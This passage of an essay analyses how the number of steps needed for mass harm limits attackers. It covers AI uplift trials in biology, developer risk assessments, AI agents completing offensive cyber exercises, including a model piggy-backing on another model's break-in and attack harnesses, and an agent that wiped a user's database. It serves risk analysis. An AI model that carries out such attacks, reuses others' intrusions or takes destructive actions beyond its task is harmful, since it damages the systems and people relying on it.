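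AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it.

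The result for the whole sequence is based on only nine successes, so it can't rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The task was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials and never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they couldn't practise or study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks.

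Lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so about four in five seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried an approach that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

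A computer could solve the problem of choosing an approach, but the models of 2025 often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. As a rough estimate, if better advice had led all 60 people to use a workable approach and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. Four of the original 12 went on to complete all three tasks. At the same rate, about eight of the 77 would have finished the sequence. The success rate would have doubled to 11%, with nearly nine in ten still failing. Newer models would probably help with the other tasks too, so the true figure for 2026 could be higher.

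The premise about long sequences therefore worked against the attacker in this trial. AI could improve most steps a little without noticeably raising the number of people who finished. The trial is weak evidence about today's models, though, and a trial of the same size with the models of late 2026 would be far more informative.

### What AI developers now report

Anthropic's assessment of its recent models is more worrying than the trial. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

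This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. The model is more than a year newer than most of those in the trial, and Anthropic was considering people with some technical training. "Meaningfully help" is also a much lower standard than enabling someone to succeed. A company choosing safeguards has good reason to act before anyone has demonstrated the danger in a laboratory.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of the next version in November. Teams of experts used the model in demanding planning exercises, and most said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without it. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it could overrate a minor variation on existing work or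 cite research that was only loosely relevant. This kind of judgement is at the hard end of Jia and colleagues' scale, among skills that take people years to learn.

Some developers still test only written plans. To compare its Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, the company Reflection had a novice plan a laboratory project with each model's help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that this small trial did not measure laboratory skill or show whether the plans would work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test that is closer to bench work, with 100 tasks in which agents interpret the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of an ordinary laboratory. An agent that does this well could supply some of the judgement that a novice lacks, although a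 person or a robot would still have to do the physical work.

Safeguards add steps for anyone who wants such help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version of the model has strong biology safeguards and that organisations must apply for the less restricted version. A would-be attacker has to get around those safeguards, deceive the people who check applications, or use a different model.

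### Attacks that need little skill

Persson and Savulescu's driver, who could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, needs no laboratories, scientists or years of research. In Nice in July 2016, one man drove a hired lorry through a crowd and killed 86 people, more than six times as many as died in Aum's subway attack.

A person with ordinary skills can kill dozens of people in a few steps, but that doesn't mean the same person could kill on the scale Aum wanted. A lorry can kill only the people in its path, and the next attack needs another driver and another crowd. Killing 100,000 people this way would take more than 1,100 attacks as deadly as the one in Nice, while police and city authorities responded to each. Aum wanted weapons that would kill huge numbers without so many separate attacks, but it never made one that worked on that scale.

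AI advice also makes little difference to an attack that most adults already know how to carry out. It can help much more with a long and difficult project, for the same reason that correcting mistakes helped the sixty-step plan far more than the three-step one. Improvements in AI are therefore more likely to ease the long route to mass killing than to make a smaller, simpler attack quicker.

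## How the number of steps changes with the size of the harm

The lorry attack in Nice took far fewer steps than Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to kill on a vast scale. There is a general reason why larger harms tend to take more steps, and Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give it for the largest harm of all. They ask why most damaging processes have almost no chance of wiping out humanity, and answer that such a process has to get past three layers of defence. People try to prevent it from starting, they respond before it becomes a global catastrophe, and enough of them may survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. The probability of extinction is therefore

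p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance that the process causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that humanity then dies out. If each is 10%, one such process in ten causes a catastrophe, but only one in a thousand causes extinction.

### Four stages

The same reasoning works for smaller harms. To do large and lasting damage, an agent has to reach the target, set off the damage, make it spread, and outlast the people who respond and repair. It helps to separate the first two stages because access matters so much for AI agents. A stage is empty if the agent has nothing to do in it.

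| Stage | One company's database | A region without electricity for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | empty, if the owner has given the agent access | break into many power companies, then into the systems that control the grid |
| Set off the damage | one command | cut the supply in many places at about the same time |
| Make it spread | empty, because all the data is in one place | repeat the attack at each company, or make one failure cause others |
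| Outlast the response | empty if there is no other copy | keep the supply off while engineers work to restore it |

Grigorev's agent had to act at only one of these stages. Hidden copies of his data and PocketOS's existed, so permanent loss would have required more steps.

The blackout required work at every stage. In Ukraine, the first two stages took the attackers at least six months at just three companies, and the blackout ended within six hours. To black out a whole region for weeks, they would have had to learn more networks and find a way to keep repair crews from restoring power. A blackout that long and widespread would also have brought in governments, armies and neighbouring power companies. By contrast, few people outside PocketOS and its customers had any reason to help restore its database.

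### Repeating a small harm

An agent could also try to cause a large harm by repeating a small one. Suppose it wants to wipe the data of 1,000 companies and needs five steps for each. That makes 5,000 steps in total, but a failure at one company doesn't undo the damage at another. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would succeed at about 774 of the companies, whereas it would almost certainly fail at a single task that required all 5,000 steps to go right.

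So an unreliable agent could do a lot of harm in total if nobody reacted. But suppose each attack has a 2% chance of exposing the method, after which all the remaining companies protect themselves. The agent would then make about 50 attempts on average and succeed at about 39 companies. Its chance of making all 1,000 attempts without exposing the method would be about one in 600 million. Because one exposure stops the later attacks from working, many short attacks are rather like one long chain of steps.

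Damage can also grow without further work by the agent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish cascades, in which damage grows through many moderate increases, from leverage, in which it grows through very few but enormous ones. An epidemic is a cascade, and most cascades continue without anyone deciding to continue them. If a self-copying program doubles the number of computers it occupies every hour, it will go from one computer to more than a million in 20 hours, even though the agent released it only once. Defenders can act at any time during those 20 hours, and if they stop it after ten, it will have reached only about a thousand computers. They have fewer chances to intervene against leverage, but they can prevent most of the damage by blocking a single step.

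### Stored destructive capacity

Larger harms generally take more steps, except when other people have already taken most of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think such leverage is more common in technological and social systems designed to concentrate power or control. Their examples include nuclear war, which a few individuals within a larger chain of command could trigger, and attacks on weak points in global infrastructure.

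| Stored capacity | What others have already done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenal | built the weapons and the means to deliver them | get an order that the crews accept as valid |
| Software update channel | connected millions of computers to one source | gain control of the channel, pass its checks, and do damage that lasts after the source withdraws the update |
| Administrator account | granted access to everything in one organisation | give the commands, and deal with any copies kept elsewhere |
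| Self-copying program | written software that spreads by itself | release it, and keep ahead of the people who block it |

Each of these leaves a different amount of work. An administrator account removes the first stage but may not help damage spread beyond one company. CrowdStrike's update channel provided reach and spread, but most of the computers it crashed were working again within ten days. A nuclear arsenal comes closest to covering all four stages, because nobody can repair a destroyed city in time to save the people in it.

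The important number for an AI agent is therefore how many steps separate its permissions from one of these stores. An agent that tidies files on a laptop is many steps from an arsenal. An agent that prepares software releases for a company with millions of customers may be one approval away from all of those customers' computers, even if its everyday work looks just as routine.

### Easy nukes

Nuclear weapons also show how much the difficulty of the earlier steps matters. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

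Bostrom argues that secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. A government could ban research in physics, but it would have to close university departments without explaining why, and some of the students it expelled would work out the reason. It could try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. His optimistic version ends with many cities destroyed, others abandoned, and the survivors under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

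Bostrom notes that even in this world, one person would find it hard to destroy civilisation, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The danger comes from the number of people who could each destroy one city. If a billion people could make such a bomb and one in five million of them would use it, we should expect about 200 attacks. If only 100,000 people could make one, the expected number would be 0.02. Each attacker needs to complete only a few steps, and the response can't come quickly enough to stop the rest.

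Bostrom argues that a weapon can be harder to make and still threaten civilisation if it is more destructive. He compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon were a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If it were a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. He gives Aum as an example of a group that would have tried.

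This is a thought experiment. Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology exists, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes.

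Hanson's objection is a good reason not to assume that easy mass destruction is coming. It is less useful for judging the risk of a sudden discovery, which would not appear in past data. Bostrom's example shows that mass destruction takes many steps because of particular facts about materials and technology, so we can't infer the number of steps from the size of the harm alone.

The example also shows that a task can take hundreds of steps and still be easy for the person who wants it done, if an AI agent takes nearly all of them. The number of people who could cause the harm then depends on how many can use the agent, and the large number of steps protects us only if the agent is likely to fail or refuse.

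### Nuclear false alarms

States that keep nuclear weapons ready for quick use have deliberately reduced the number of steps needed to launch them, then added other steps as safeguards. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, wrongly showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers then checked the radars and satellites, found no sign of missiles, and cancelled the alert.

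The usual explanation for the NORAD false alarm is a single human mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, for example, attributes it to a technician who put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. Software for testing the computers had moved into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how.

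Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. NORAD's routine messages normally showed "000" missiles, but on 3 June some of the zeros became twos, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip, although Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The warning sensors again showed nothing unusual, so commanders took the alert no further.

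In each of these alarms, a small fault was enough to start preparations for nuclear war, but not the war itself. The check worked because the radars and satellites did not depend on the faulty display. A second screen fed by the same computer would have shown the same false attack, adding a step but no protection.

Brown called the people who read the warning data "human safeguards" and told Carter there was no chance that a false alert would lead to anything irretrievable. The National Security Archive also cites two critics. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or high political tension. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thinks the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles during an attack.

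Sagan's point matters because added steps protect less when one condition weakens several of them. As an illustration, suppose a country has 80 false alarms over several decades, each with a one in a thousand chance of getting past every check. The chance that at least one gets through is about 8%. If tension raised the chance to one in a hundred for every alarm, the total would be 55%. We can't tell from the record which is closer to the truth. Four harmless alarms are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any chance of disaster up to about 53% per alarm. The Arms Control Association concludes that the world was lucky, which may be right, but we can't determine how lucky from the alarms alone.

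Added steps also take time. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, but one system for detecting missiles from nearby submarines gave only three to seven. The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it developed Perimeter, which could launch a semi-automatic strike under certain conditions, though a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act. Companies face a much milder version of this choice with AI agents, because each approval they require slows the agent.

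### Tools and other people's work

Stored capacity can also be software or an earlier break-in. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which human participants had eight hours to complete three attack exercises, and half of them could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. Nearly everyone failed the harder exercises, with or without AI.

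Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, using simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the full set cost less than $20. The operator did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding. The newer models were better, but they could also run commands through Claude Code, whereas the earlier participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves.

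During these tests, one AI model saved time and money by using what a different model had already achieved on the same target, which Sperisen and colleagues call a piggy-back attack. They observed this only once, on undefended targets, so it is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real network. But it is a clear example of an attacker benefiting from earlier steps that someone else took without meaning to help it. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave the next intruder with far fewer steps to take.

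The consulting firm Booz Allen found a larger effect from tools in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It ranked 18 AI models, working without special tools, by the average of two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for progress through a seven-stage break-in. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness, software that gives a model tools and memory and helps it recover from failures, and reports that Claude Sonnet with the harness "rivaled" Mythos.

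There are several reasons for caution. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting attacks by AI agents. It also found that the report contradicts itself by scoring all nine leading models zero on a real, previously unseen flaw and then crediting Mythos with understanding that flaw well enough to exploit it. The word "rivaled" is also vaguer than a score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored zero for finding flaws and 27 for the break-in, while Mythos scored 74 and 86. A harness could plausibly help a lot with the break-in, but it is harder to see how it would give a model the ability to find flaws.

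The general effect is believable even if its size is uncertain. A model that gets through each of seven stages 60% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets through each stage 90% of the time will finish about 48%. Such an improvement could come without any change to the model if someone else has done part of the work by writing software that records what has failed and prompts the model to try again. This software, called a harness, could also replace several steps with a single command.

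### Short ways to do good

Tools shorten useful work in the same way. Claude Code is a harness, and most people use it to write software. Update channels deliver repairs far more often than they cause crashes. CrowdStrike's channel once crashed computers, but its purpose is to protect them.

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites, released four new versions to fix two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, either flaw would let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. A server's administrator can often install such a fix with one command, and doing so may prevent a break-in that would have taken an attacker many steps.

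A great deal of work came before that command. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them. The PHP Foundation and others then spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before announcing the flaws to the public. The flaws stayed mostly secret until then, and the immediate wave of mass break-ins that many people expected did not come.

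Server operators also had a lot to do after the public release. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came four days before the release, mass activity began soon after it, and many servers run outdated versions.

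This apparent case of the defender's dilemma compares a small harm, breaking into one server, with a very large benefit, protecting millions. Once the fix and the attack both exist, protecting one server takes about as few steps as breaking into one. An attacker who wants to take over millions of servers has to reach them all, just as the defenders do. The defenders began with a list of the largest hosts, permission to change their servers and months of warning.

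Donations are another short route to a large benefit. If a charity saves one life for every $5,000 it spends (a figure chosen for illustration), a gift of $430,000 will save 86 lives, the number of people the lorry driver killed in Nice. The donor makes one bank transfer, and the charity's staff already know what to do with the money. The donation and the attack can therefore take the same number of final actions, but their costs are very different. Hiring a lorry costs very little, while somebody had to earn the $430,000, which takes most people many years.

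### What remains of the asymmetry

When we count the prior steps for both destruction and construction, much of the apparent difference between them disappears. At least three differences remain, but they don't all favour destruction.

Destruction can reuse work the victim has already done, as when Grigorev's agent used his setup program to destroy his database. A builder can also use existing tools, but those tools can't recreate contents that exist nowhere else. If a copy exists, restoring it may take only one command, and most of the difference in steps disappears.

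Cooperation favours construction, especially on a large scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that people tend to recognise and expand processes that help them, and to avoid or discourage those that harm them. A useful project can therefore attract people who take some of the remaining steps, while a destructive one creates opponents who add steps. Such help is not guaranteed. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is short of money even though large technology companies depend on its work. But few website operators needed persuading that the fix would benefit them, whereas anyone trying to break into their servers would have had to act against their wishes.

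Finally, the same action can require much more precision to help than to harm. An agent that controls an update channel can publish a repair or a damaging file with the same command. The repair has to work on nearly every computer that receives it, while an accidental fault can do serious harm by crashing only some of them. An error-prone agent with such a channel is therefore more dangerous than one would expect from counting its actions, unless updates go out in stages.
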